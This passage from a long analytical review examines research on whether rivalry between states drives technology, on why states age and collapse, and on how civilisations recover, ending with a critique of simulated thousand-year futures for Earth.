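Peter Turchin helped to launch the Seshat databank to test theories like this one. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) followed 373 societies in 35 regions over almost 10,000 years, ending with the Industrial Revolution. Each region, such as the area around Rome or the Big Island of Hawaii, is about 100 kilometres across. For every century, the researchers recorded which of 46 military technologies a society used on a significant scale. They combined metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications into a single score.

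They then looked for things that predicted the score a century later. These had the clearest effects in the best model:

| Predictor, one century earlier | Effect on the weapons score |
|---|---|
| Iron working and horse riding | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Weapons of societies with related languages | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Roads | 0.027 |
| Farm yields | 0.020 |

The units are standard deviations, a measure of how widely the regions differ. A region one standard deviation ahead in iron and riding would have a weapons score 0.047 standard deviations higher a century later. This gain looks small because a society's weapons depend mostly on those it already had. If the region kept all of each century's gain, its advantage would reach almost half a standard deviation after a thousand years. The effect of farm yields is the least certain, since it disappeared in some checks.

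The size of a state and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference. Arabia, for example, had only small states in the early first millennium, but around AD 300 it adopted much of the weaponry used elsewhere in Eurasia as trade drew it closer to Rome and Persia.

The effect of world population fits a model that the economist Michael Kremer helped to develop:

dT/dt = kNT

Here T is the level of technology, N is world population and k is a constant. Technology can grow without rivalry in this model, because more people means more potential inventors and more existing technology gives them more to build on. However, world population is the same for every region in a given century, so it cannot explain why one region overtook another. It also rose through most of the period and may be a proxy for something else that rose with it.

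Turchin and colleagues did not measure rivalry directly. A town near the Silk Roads was exposed to more foreign ideas but also to more foreign armies, and its position alone does not show which mattered. The researchers think mounted archers from the Eurasian steppe set off an arms race, in which farming states copied the cavalry and developed better armour and walls to resist it. Regions came to share the same weapons, but the data do not show whether a given state copied a weapon or conquerors brought it.

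Having well-armed regions nearby did not help predict a region's weapons once the model included the other factors, which counts against a simple version of the theory. The test is weak, though, because the 35 regions are scattered around the world and rarely include a society's actual neighbours.

The study supports the narrower claim that a state's weapons depended more on the world around it than on its own size or institutions. Competition would produce that pattern, but so would trade that carried new weapons to people who did not feel threatened.

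### War, farming and the size of states

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used the same databank to ask why states grew. They measured each society's size, its levels of hierarchy and how specialised its government was. They then tested 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class divisions and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, in more than 100,000 combinations. Only farming and warfare consistently predicted growth. The spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest effect on all three measures.

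Their equation for size is

S(next century) = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16I

Each one-point increase in S means ten times as many people, so 5 is about 100,000 and 6 about a million. A is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, L is the number of years since farming became common, and I is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry and 2 for one with both.

A hypothetical society with a yield of 1.5 tonnes and 5,000 years of farming behind it settles at about 110,000 people without iron or cavalry. When both arrive, it doubles in size within a century, is eight times as large after four centuries, and levels off at about two million. In the historical record, very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry in each major part of Eurasia.

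Hawaii changed much faster. Several chiefdoms ruled the islands when James Cook arrived in 1778. Soon afterwards one ruler, Kamehameha, obtained Western weapons and used them to unite the archipelago. His defeated rivals resemble the tribes in Schmookler's parable.

However, rivalry alone does not seem to have been enough to drive technology. After cavalry spread, states kept fighting one another, but the largest empires stayed at around 3 million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder allowed bigger ones. Empires grew in bursts that followed particular inventions. Mounted warfare, apparently invented only once, came from herders north of the Black Sea who had no state.

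This study is also difficult to use as evidence that competition drives technology, because Turchin and colleagues measure the intensity of warfare partly by the variety of a society's weapons and armour. They reason that people pay for armour when their neighbours threaten them, and they report that this measure agrees closely with a separate one of how severe wars were. The weapons measure may be good enough for explaining the growth of states, but it cannot be used to show that rivalry produced the weapons, because the weapons are themselves counted as evidence of rivalry.

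### Disputes over the databank

Seshat relies on experts to judge what societies did, often from very little evidence. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, describe how this went wrong in a different Seshat study, published in *Nature* in 2019, which concluded that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Beheim and colleagues found that most of the relevant data were missing and that the researchers had counted the gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. Using only the observed data reversed the result, and the researchers withdrew the paper in 2021.

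The two studies of weapons and states handle gaps more carefully. Where information about a possible cause is missing, they repeat the analysis with a range of plausible values, and the weapons study leaves gaps in the weapons score unfilled. These methods cannot correct for societies that are missing from the data altogether. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos note that the societies in Seshat tend to be larger and more complex than those in comparable databases. A small society that refused new weapons would probably not be included, whether it was wiped out as a result or lived in peace.

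Some specialists accept the data but doubt the conclusions. In 2025 Turchin published *The Great Holocene Transformation*, a book based on this research. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory*, one of several critical responses, compares his account with other databases and finds that states formed in many different ways. Two of the critics, Feinman and Kradin, also co-authored both Seshat studies.

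The historian Walter Scheidel is more sympathetic. In *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026), he complains that historians mostly ignore such work and are poorer for it. But he thinks the Inca empire remains a serious problem for the theory. The Incas had no horses or iron weapons, and he does not believe llamas can explain how they came to rule such a large and varied territory.

### Cardwell's law

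A different argument for competition starts from an observation by Donald Cardwell, a British historian of technology, who remarked in the 1970s that no nation had stayed highly creative for more than a short period of its history. The economic historian Joel Mokyr named this Cardwell's law and proposed an explanation. New techniques threaten people who have money and skill invested in the old ones. The longer a society has been successful, the more such people it has and the better they are at persuading rulers to protect them.

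If one government ruled everyone, vested interests could stop progress everywhere. With many independent states, another can take the lead when one falls behind. Suppose each society is inventive in only one century out of five. A world with a single society would be inventive 20% of the time, but in a world of ten societies whose inventive periods came independently, at least one would be inventive 89% of the time.

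This works even if the states never threaten one another. Christopher Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage and went to Spain. When the Ming court ended long-distance voyages in the 1430s, Chinese admirals had no other emperor to ask for support. Fragmentation gives inventors a choice of patrons, and it gives rulers a reason to listen if they fear that a rival will accept what they refuse. Mokyr thought both were important in early modern Europe, where scholars could also write to one another across borders and move when a government persecuted them.

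Cardwell's law implies that under a world authority, established interests might slowly bring technology to a halt, even if the founders wanted it to advance. There would be no foreign country whose progress could embarrass them. That would suit people who want technological stasis, but it could be fatal for anyone counting on new vaccines to end a dangerous period.

### Europe after Rome

Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) extends the argument back to the fall of the western empire. At its height Rome ruled about four in five Europeans, and no later empire came close to that for long. China, by contrast, was repeatedly reunited after breaking apart. Scheidel thinks Europe's lasting division made its later growth possible. Kings had to compete with each other and bargain with towns, nobles and the Church, so no ruler could suppress a new idea or a profitable trade across the whole continent.

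He gives much of the credit to geography. Most of Europe lay far from the steppe, whereas northern China bordered it, and the need to resist mounted raiders favoured large states there. This agrees with Turchin's findings on cavalry. It also points to a possibility that simpler theories of competition leave out, which is that one state can win and end the contest. If large empires then have less reason to innovate, rivalry eventually slows technology by removing the competition that had encouraged it.

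The usual counterexample to the claim that competition drives technology is Song China. The Song dynasty lasted from 960 to 1279 and ruled most of the Chinese population for its first century and a half. During the dynasty, people developed movable type, gunpowder weapons, government paper money and the use of the compass at sea. No European country of the time matched that record, so a large unified state could evidently be very inventive.

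But the Song also had dangerous neighbours. In 1005 they agreed to send the Liao empire to their north 100,000 ounces of silver and 200,000 bolts of silk every year, and in 1127 they lost northern China to another rival. They were short of good pasture for horses, which gave them a strong reason to try gunpowder. The historian Tonio Andrade has argued that Chinese guns kept up with European ones for centuries and fell behind mainly during the long peace after the 1750s, when the Qing dynasty had no serious rivals left. This is some of the best evidence that rivalry drives technology, because it compares one civilisation with itself at different times, though it applies much better to guns than to printing or paper money.

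Fragmentation did not reliably produce invention either. India was divided among warring kingdoms for most of the period after the sixth century and did not industrialise first. Europe had been divided for about a thousand years before it began to dominate other continents. Scheidel can answer that division was necessary but not sufficient. But with only one Industrial Revolution to study, nobody can tell how many of Europe's other peculiarities were also necessary. The Seshat results do not settle the matter, because a large state may be surrounded by equally large enemies, and the weapons study did not count each state's rivals.

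### Hanson's fear of too little competition

The American economist Robin Hanson accepts that competition between companies improves technology, but he worries that competition between cultures has become too weak to keep their habits healthy. In the past, a people whose customs led them to have too few children or neglect their defences would lose ground to others. Today peace and wealth let such a people survive. Travel and trade have also mixed the world's elites into something close to a single culture, so bad habits can spread everywhere, with no healthier rival culture to replace them. Hanson calls this *cultural drift*.

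The speed of change makes the problem worse. By his estimates, the farming economy took about a thousand years to double, while the industrial economy takes about twenty, so a modern culture has to adjust to fifty doublings in the time a farming culture had for one. He also blames a change of attitude about a century ago, when people began to admire those who overturned customs more than those who preserved them.

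In his recent essays, Hanson predicts that the present civilisation will decline and that others with quite different values will replace it. The likely successors include close-knit religious groups that have many children, like the Hutterites in Bostrom's example. He thinks even AI able to do most jobs would not help, because a society of such machines would also need healthy norms.

He offers two main kinds of evidence. The first is that empires of the farming era rose and fell in cycles of about 300 years, often apparently because their norms decayed before an invader arrived. He reasons that if the whole world is now one civilisation, it will fall too, and the fall will be larger. The second is falling birth rates, which he sees as a harmful habit that has already spread around the world.

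Contraception, education and the cost of housing may explain low birth rates without any general decay of culture. The evidence from empires is weaker. Hanson has no measure of how healthy a society's norms were before it fell, so it is easy to find decay afterwards in any society that collapsed. Earlier civilisations also fell among rivals ready to take their land, and a single world civilisation would have no such rivals. It is doubtful that a single world civilisation exists, because China, India and the United States differ so much in politics and religion.

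Hanson's argument has the same structure as Waring and colleagues' argument about the environment, with norms in place of natural resources. His preferred remedy is for a large group to adopt a goal that people can measure and hold sacred, such as the date by which a million people live in space, and to choose policies that bring that date closer. This would replace selection with deliberate choice. It assumes that people can agree on a goal and keep wanting it for centuries, which his account of cultural drift gives reason to doubt.

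### Technologies that spread without a race

Many inventions spread because people wanted them, regardless of what rivals were doing. Surgeons in Boston gave the first public demonstration of ether as an anaesthetic in October 1846, and surgeons in London were using it before the end of the year. It spread because patients wanted it and other doctors could easily copy the method, not because countries needed it to win wars.

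Scott Alexander, whose essay on Moloch describes how competition traps people, argued in 2023 that leading in most technologies does not give a country lasting power over others. He asked who had won the race for electricity. Thomas Edison grew rich, but the United States did not come to rule other countries, and every developed country now has electric power. Companies also competed hard to sell cars and computers, and some countries led for decades without gaining a permanent hold over the rest. Alexander made an exception for some military inventions in wartime, above all the atomic bomb.

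Critics replied that a lead can matter a great deal before others catch up. Karl Benz, a German, built one of the first practical cars and had his first factory in Germany, but the United States dominated car making for the first half of the twentieth century. In the Second World War, American armies moved by truck while much of the German army still relied on horses. But Germany was also short of oil and had less industry overall, so a lead in car making would probably not have saved it.

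The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to control technology by ending rivalry between states. Peace between the great powers would remove one reason to build better missiles, but companies would still develop anything customers would buy, including tools that might help someone engineer a virus. A country can usually adopt a commercial technology ten years late without serious harm. Being late with a weapon is riskier, although the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

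## What the record of past states says about collapse and recovery

Partly because earlier empires seem to have weakened with age, Hanson predicts that the present civilisation will decline. Researchers have tested for this weakening by comparing the risks that young and old states faced.

### Whether states grow more fragile with age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, borrowed *survival analysis* from medicine. This method uses the lifespans in a group to estimate the risk that a member who has reached a given age will die soon afterwards. In people, the risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). For states, the risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off.

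The main dataset covered 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800. In the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, adds that 291 societies from the Seshat databank showed the same pattern.

Invented figures show how ageing changes survival. Suppose that one kind of state has a constant 0.5% yearly risk of ending, while another's risk rises steadily from 0.2% to 0.8% over 200 years and then stays there:

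| Age reached | Constant risk | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 61% | 70% |
| 200 years | 37% | 37% |
| 400 years | 14% | 7% |
| 1,000 years | 0.7% | 0.06% |

An earlier study of 42 empires found that the risk of collapse stayed constant as they aged. According to Roman, the writer Nassim Taleb has proposed that the longer human institutions have survived, the longer they are likely to continue. The new results fit neither idea for young states. Beyond 200 years, however, the risk was roughly constant, so states have no fixed lifespan, and a few have lasted for millennia.

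The word "ending" covers very different events. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) mostly uses the end dates that historians commonly accept. Some mark a complete breakdown of government and society. Others mark Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that brought a new dynasty to power in China. According to CSER, Kemp's research centre, a stricter version of the data counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years. The study therefore measures the fall of states, which in many cases involved few deaths and no loss of technology.

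The researchers' result held when they left out dynasties, which often end in a family quarrel. They also tried early and late dates for each state, because historians can reasonably date the end of the Byzantine Empire, for example, to 1204 or 1453.

Missing states are a more serious problem. Kemp included a state only if its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma, which leaves out realms that fell apart when their founder died. Short-lived states also leave fewer records. Both gaps make young states look safer than they were, so some of the apparent ageing may be due to the missing states. The study also does not show what causes ageing. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that exploit the public, which fit the theories of Tainter, Turchin and Kemp about equally well.

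### One curve for fourteen empires

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose a specific cause. They fitted the territory of 14 empires, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany, to the equation

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt))

Here x is the empire's area as a share of its peak, t is the number of years since the peak, r sets the speed of expansion, and α is the rate at which the burden of running the empire grows. The empire expands before the peak, when t is negative and e^(αt) is below 1, and shrinks afterwards, when e^(αt) is above 1. Roman and colleagues call this growing burden the chronophage, or time-eater. For Britain, the best-fitting α is about 7% a year. They compare this with the Colonial Service, which grew by 5 to 7% a year, from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

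This is weak evidence for Tainter's theory, because the equation makes decline inevitable. The burden grows at the same rate whatever the empire does, even when it has less land to govern. Roman and colleagues also smoothed the record by removing sudden losses of territory, which they took to be quirks of how historians had reported the areas. One was a 90% fall in the Portuguese Empire's area between 1820 and 1822, but most of that loss was real and sudden, because Brazil declared independence in 1822. The curve also fits Nazi Germany, which foreign armies destroyed, so a good fit is little evidence of why an empire fell.

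### The warning signal in Pueblo timber

Better evidence of weakening before a crisis comes from the American Southwest, where archaeologists can often tell from a beam's outermost ring the year the tree was felled. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used yearly counts of felled trees as a rough record of building between about AD 500 and 1300. Building boomed and then declined several times, and the declines marked five transformations in which people abandoned old ways of living and adopted new beliefs, settlements and pottery styles.

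The warning signal they looked for is called *critical slowing down*. A resilient society soon returns to normal after a bad harvest, while a fragile one takes longer. A simple equation captures this:

next year's deviation = φ × this year's deviation + a new shock

The deviation is how far building is above or below its usual level, and φ is the fraction of it that carries over from one year to the next. After two years, 4% of a shock remains if φ is 0.2, and 64% remains if φ is 0.8. Shocks that fade slowly also accumulate, so building fluctuates more widely. Its variance, a measure of this fluctuation, is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), which is about 2.7 times as large when φ is 0.8 as when it is 0.2. Rising φ and rising variance together suggest that a society is becoming less able to recover.

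Both rose before four of the five transformations. The researchers estimate that random variation would produce such a consistent rise in φ only about 0.4% of the time. Drought alone does not explain the pattern, because maize harvests had been just as poor at other times without a transformation. Scheffer and colleagues think that village growth made food harder to produce and increased inequality and violence, until a setback that people would once have tolerated led them to abandon their way of life.

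The exception was the last and most dramatic transformation, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late thirteenth century. The signals before it were erratic, and the farmers left as the climate turned severe. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside pressures, although the period was too short for a reliable test. The farmers moved south and southeast, and their descendants still live in New Mexico and Arizona.

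To use this signal as a warning today, we would also need to know how often it gives false alarms. The researchers examined the decades before known collapses in building, but they did not look for societies in which φ and the variance rose and no transformation followed.

### Populations that kept recovering

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) studied populations instead of governments or ways of life, comparing 16 regions on six continents over 30,000 years. It used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a guide to population size, and found 154 downturns with a median length of 98 years.

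They measured *resistance*, which is higher when the population falls less, and *resilience*, which is higher when it recovers more of the loss:

resistance = 1 − 2(b − x)/(b + (b − x))

resilience = 2(b − x)/((b − x) + (b − e)) − 1

Here b is the population at the start of the downturn, x is the lowest population and e is the population at the end. If a population of 100 falls to 60 and climbs back to 90, resistance is 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. Resilience is 1 for a full recovery and 0 for no recovery.

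Populations with more frequent downturns scored higher on both resistance and resilience. How often downturns occurred accounted for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience. Farmers and herders suffered downturns more often than most other groups. Riris and colleagues suggest that survivors learned from each crisis and passed on what worked, such as better knowledge of the land or ties with neighbours who could help.

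The frequency measure may exaggerate the effect. For each downturn, it divides the number the region had experienced so far by the length of that downturn. A region's third downturn therefore has a frequency ten times higher if it lasts 50 years than if it lasts 500. Short downturns may also tend to be mild, in which case the formula would produce a link between frequency and resistance even if nobody had learned anything.

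If the effect is real, it does not contradict the study of ageing states, because a government can become more fragile while the people it rules get better at surviving its fall. The finding could still be bad news for rich countries, since trade and insurance now protect most of their citizens from the small crises in which earlier populations may have learned to cope.

### A simulation of states that split or lose wars

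*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulates Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BC to AD 1500 to see how internal crises and conquest work together. The map is divided into regions of about 25,000 square kilometres. Each state has farmers and a smaller class of warriors, and it takes a neighbouring region if it can send 20% more warriors there than the defender. When the state can expand no further, the warriors go on having children, which produces what Turchin calls a surplus elite. Once their number in any region reaches 85% of what the land can support, the state splits in two and the halves fight a civil war.

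In the simulation, 30% of states broke up in this way and their rivals annexed the rest. Size protected a state from conquest but not from its own elite, and all the largest empires eventually split. The first states in empty country lasted about 500 years, but the states that formed when they broke up lasted only about 200 because they started with more warriors. At the model's basic growth rate of 1.35% a year, which slows as the land fills up, a population takes about 470 years to grow from 1% to 85% of its limit. A population that starts at 28% reaches 85% in about 200 years.

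Over 32 runs, the model explained 73% of the variation in where large states had existed. That is impressive for a few simple rules, but Bennett chose some of them to match history. For example, he set the population at which steppe tribes united so that the first confederation appeared at the right time. He also built civil wars into the model, so the 30% figure depends on the threshold he chose. The model has no plagues, and after AD 500 it produces a few large empires in Europe instead of many small states.

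In this model, a state collapses by splitting in two. Farmers keep farming, people still know how to work iron, and rivals soon take over any land a state cannot hold. The total population grows for most of the 3,000 years, even as individual states fall.

### How well researchers have tested these theories

Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, whose review described the problems with Seshat, also counted how often researchers in this field test their theories. They found 127 works published between 2003 and 2026. Of the 35 that dealt mainly with structural-demographic theory, 16 applied it to particular cases and only two set out to test it. One of the two assessed Turchin's forecast for 2010 to 2020, and Turchin was its first author. He wrote or co-wrote about a third of the 127 works.

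Applying a theory is a weaker check than testing it, because a test would also have to include societies that had surplus elites but stayed peaceful. Researchers in this field can reject their own ideas when they test them: in another study, Kondor and Turchin asked whether exhausted soil could explain the booms and busts of early farming populations, and concluded that it could not.

### How Rapa Nui changed from a warning to a counterexample

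The best-known story of a society that destroyed itself comes from Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, about 3,500 kilometres off Chile. Polynesians settled it around 1200 and carved nearly a thousand stone statues. In *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond argued that the islanders cut down their palm forest, partly to move the statues, and then suffered famine, war and cannibalism. On his account, the population had fallen from perhaps 15,000 to a few thousand by the time Dutch ships arrived in 1722. Diamond saw the island as a warning to the whole world because its people, like humanity as a whole, had nowhere else to go.

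Two studies published in 2024 found no sign of that fall in population. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the DNA of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. After a severe crash, the descendants of the few survivors share unusually long stretches of identical DNA. The researchers found instead that the population had grown steadily from the thirteenth century until the 1860s.

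In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis for Rapa Nui*, Davis and colleagues used satellite images to measure the rock gardens where islanders grew sweet potatoes. The stones protected the soil from wind and kept it moist. The gardens covered only about 0.76 square kilometres, less than a fifth of the lowest earlier estimate. Together with fish and other crops, they could have fed about 3,000 people, close to the number Europeans found. If the population never reached the 15,000 assumed in accounts of a collapse, it did not fall sharply before Europeans arrived.

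The DNA study could have missed a brief or moderate decline, and the satellite study may have missed gardens that later sheep farming destroyed. The forest did disappear, probably partly because rats ate the palm nuts, but the islanders seem to have adapted. The documented collapse came later, after slave raiders from Peru took away about a third of the population in 1862 and 1863. Smallpox followed, and by 1877 only about 110 people remained.

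### What changes when there are no neighbours

Past societies that lost a skill could often learn it again from someone else. When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost their script, which mainly palace clerks had used. They had no writing for about four centuries, until they adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from what is now Lebanon. The Greek palaces were part of a network of Bronze Age states that broke down within a few decades. The Phoenician cities escaped even this unusually wide collapse, and Egypt survived in a weaker form.

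Tasmania may show what can happen without such neighbours. Rising seas cut it off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its people later stopped making bone tools and catching most kinds of fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that a small, isolated population loses difficult skills because there are too few experts to learn from. Other researchers think the Tasmanians stopped because they found better things to eat and wear.

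Today one country's fall would leave nearly 200 others with the same science and machines. In that respect the modern world is much safer than Mycenaean Greece, because knowledge would have to disappear almost everywhere to be lost. But trade and finance couple countries tightly, so trouble also spreads between them. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes a warning from Kemp and colleagues that instability in a superpower such as the United States could set off a chain of failures abroad. If those failures reached every industrial country, the survivors would have no outside society to learn from, as the Greeks had learned from the Phoenicians.

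The 200-year pattern for states cannot show how likely this is. Kemp says it is unclear whether the present world system ages as individual states did. There is only one such system, so nobody can do a survival analysis.

### Whether a global collapse would be permanent

The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in 1964 that industrial civilisation was "a one-shot affair". He thought that once the coal, oil and rich metal ores were gone, no later society could climb back from primitive conditions, however clever its people were.

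Fuel is the strongest part of his case. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that an acre of managed woodland yields about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. In the mid-1850s Britain mined about 65 million tons of coal a year. Replacing that with firewood would have required about 65 million acres of woodland, more than the area of Great Britain. A society limited to wood could smelt some iron, as Brazilian companies still do with charcoal from plantations, but it would struggle to industrialise on the British scale.

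However, Hoyle was wrong to assume the coal would be gone. The world still has about a trillion tonnes of proven reserves, and 1% of that would last about 150 years at the rate Britain mined in the 1850s. Some of it lies close to the surface, including thick seams in Wyoming. Oil is harder to replace, because much of what remains is deep underground or under the sea. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks recovery would be likely, but worries that burning the easily reached coal would make it harder. He sees this as a reason to leave that coal in the ground.

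After a collapse, metals may be easier to get than they were the first time, because survivors could cut steel from bridges and copper from wiring instead of mining poor ores. Soil fertility would be harder to restore where farms now depend on phosphate from a few distant mines, although smaller populations would need less food.

If a catastrophe killed 99% of the world's population, about 83 million people would survive. That is far more than were alive when farming began, and probably enough to start it again. People in the Middle East, China, Mexico and elsewhere took up farming independently, which suggests that it did not depend on one lucky discovery. Survivors would also have crops and animals that earlier farmers took thousands of years to breed. A return to farming therefore looks likely unless the soil or climate were ruined almost everywhere.

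It is less certain that industry would recover, since the Industrial Revolution happened only once and historians still disagree about why. Survivors would have a great advantage in knowing what is possible. A doctor who knows that germs cause disease can save lives with boiled water and soap, and someone who has seen a generator knows that moving a magnet near a coil of wire makes electricity. But no single person knows how to make a computer chip, and the work needs thousands of specialists whom other people must feed. Books on good paper can last for centuries, but hard drives often fail within a decade or two, so a society that took 500 years to rebuild would have lost most of what it had stored only digitally.

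Recovery also depends on what caused the collapse. A pandemic could leave factories, mines and libraries intact, but a nuclear war would destroy many of them and could also ruin harvests for years. Some dangers would remain after people recovered, such as the knowledge of how to build the weapons that caused the collapse.

A rebuilt civilisation that kept collapsing would also have to recover each time. With a 90% chance of recovery each time, the chance of coming back from seven collapses in a row is less than half. Each new civilisation might start with less coal and phosphate than the last, although a long enough gap would let forests regrow and soils recover.

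## What simulations of the next thousand years show

A civilisation that collapses and recovers may spend much of its lifespan collapsed or recovering. Its *duty cycle* is the share of its lifespan during which it is technologically active. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) estimated this share in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* by simulating ten possible futures for Earth over the next thousand years.

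### How researchers chose ten futures

The futures come from an earlier paper with almost the same title, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024). It starts with three choices about society: whether resources are scarce or plentiful, whether society is hierarchical, and whether power belongs to one person, a few, everybody or nobody. These have 16 combinations. Five choices about technology, such as whether anyone plans its development and how far machines act on their own, have 360. Pairing each combination from the first set with each from the second gives 5,760 possible futures.

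The researchers then removed combinations they judged inconsistent, such as a single ruler over a society with no hierarchy. The language model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pairing, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the decisions. Sixteen combinations remained, and the researchers merged similar ones, which left ten.

All ten futures assume that humans still exist in a thousand years, so none of them ends in extinction. Populations range from 400 million to 200 trillion, and five of the ten have stopped growing by the end. Haqq-Misra and colleagues call the futures plausible rather than probable, and warn that if a feature appears in many of them, that does not make it more likely.

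### How the simulation works

In each simulated future, a civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses the same amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random catastrophe strikes. It then lies dormant, using no resources, for a set number of years before starting again with a fraction of the original stock. Blanco and colleagues ran each future 200 times, varying most of the settings slightly.

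In this table, the number of years the first stock lasts is the stock divided by yearly use:

| Future | Description | Years the first stock lasts | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Runs without a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | One ruler rations scarce resources | 333 | 0.3% | None |
| Wild West | Rivals compete for scarce resources | 467 | 0.1% | None |
| Golden Age | Everyone has plenty, and many people share power | No limit | Zero | All |
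| Living with the Land | People have gone back to simple tools and crafts | 240 | Zero | None |
| Transhumanism | People have re-engineered nature on Earth and Mars | 25,000 | 0.05% | About two thirds |
| Sword of Damocles | Life depends on finely balanced, fragile technology | 1,600 | 0.5% | None |
| Restoration | Survivors of a collapse repair the environment | 267 | 0.1% | None |
| Ouroboros | Oligarchs rule through repeated collapses | 615 | Zero | None |
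| Deus Ex Machina | Conscious machines leave Earth and spread across the solar system | 692 | Zero | None |
| Out of Eden | Most technology has moved into space, and Earth has returned to nature | No limit | Zero | All |

Golden Age and Out of Eden have a duty cycle (the fraction of time a civilisation is active) of 1.00, and Transhumanism has one of 0.99. The seven futures that always collapse differ widely. Deus Ex Machina is active 91% of the time, Restoration 57% and Living with the Land 38%. Big Brother is Watching collapses almost ten times in a thousand years.

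Ouroboros can be worked out by hand. It starts with a stock of 800 and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. It then lies dormant for 70 years and restarts in year 685 with 35% of the original stock, or 280, which lasts about 215 years. It collapses again around year 901, lies dormant until 971 and is active for the last 29 years. Over the 1,000 years it collapses twice and is dormant for 140 years, a duty cycle of 0.86. The average over the 200 runs was 0.87.

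If Ouroboros recovered only 15% of its stock each time, the new stock would last 92 years and the civilisation would collapse three times. If it recovered 60%, the new stock would last 369 years, and the second collapse would come after year 1,000. Blanco and colleagues write that a recovery of 60% also delays the first collapse considerably. Their equations do not allow this, because nothing is recovered before the first collapse.

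### Which changes would help most

Blanco and colleagues changed one setting at a time to see which mattered most. In most of the futures that collapse, the rate of resource use and the share of the resource stock recovered after the collapse mattered most. They suggest that renewable energy could lower the rate of use, and that seed vaults and stored knowledge could raise the share recovered.

Sword of Damocles was the exception. Its resource stock would last 1,600 years, so it would get through the whole simulation without catastrophes. But with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, the first comes after about 200 years of activity on average. Reducing that chance helps more than saving resources.

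A ranking like this depends on how far each setting moves. The researchers varied yearly resource use 25-fold, from 0.1 to 2.5, but the recovered share only eightfold, from 10% to 80%. A fairer comparison changes each setting by the same factor. For Living with the Land, the model's equations give:

| Change | Duty cycle |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| Halve yearly resource use | 0.62 |
| Halve the dormant period, from 100 years to 50 | 0.48 |
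| Double the recovered share, from 10% to 20% | 0.48 |

Using less helps most because it makes the first stock and every later one last longer. Faster recovery helps as much as fuller recovery, and helps more at the extremes the researchers tried. Cutting the dormant period to five years would raise the duty cycle to about 0.87, while increasing the recovered share to 80% would raise it to 0.70. At least in this future, the speed of recovery seems to matter more than the researchers' ranking suggests.

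### What the settings decide in advance

Most of these results follow from the settings. The two futures that never collapse use up no resources and face no catastrophes, so they cannot collapse. Six of the seven that always collapse have a first stock that runs out well before year 1,000, and random variation of about 5% is too small to prevent this. Transhumanism has enough resources for 25,000 years, so its survival depends on its 0.05% yearly chance of catastrophe, which gives it a 61% chance of avoiding one for a thousand years. With only 200 runs, a result of about two thirds could differ from 61% by chance.

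The effects of government are also assumptions. Blanco and colleagues let societies with a single ruler recover in about 40 to 60 years, but with only 10 to 20% of their resources. Societies ruled by a few take 50 to 100 years, and those where everyone shares power take up to 70. The researchers say they did not base these values on observation. Of the five futures in which everyone shares power, only Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapse, while Restoration and Deus Ex Machina collapse in every run. Their conclusion that a civilisation's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design" is therefore not evidence that democracies last longer.

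Some of the simulation's settings do not fit the futures they are supposed to represent. Living with the Land has about a twentieth of today's population and energy use, and the original paper describes it as stable. In the simulation, however, it uses resources faster than any other future and collapses six or seven times. Haqq-Misra's November 2026 article, *Blue Marble Space in 1000 Years*, gives Ouroboros a cycle of about 200 years, but in the simulation it first collapses after 615 years.

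The model's most serious gap is that technology affects neither the hazard rate nor the use of resources. Technical capacity grows by a fixed amount each active year and falls after a collapse, but a society that invents fusion power runs out of resources on the same date as one that doesn't. This is why the share of technology that survives a collapse made almost no difference to the results. The researchers acknowledge that new technology could open up more resources, but the model leaves this out. The model also cannot help to settle whether growth is safer than stopping, because that depends on how technology changes the hazard rate.

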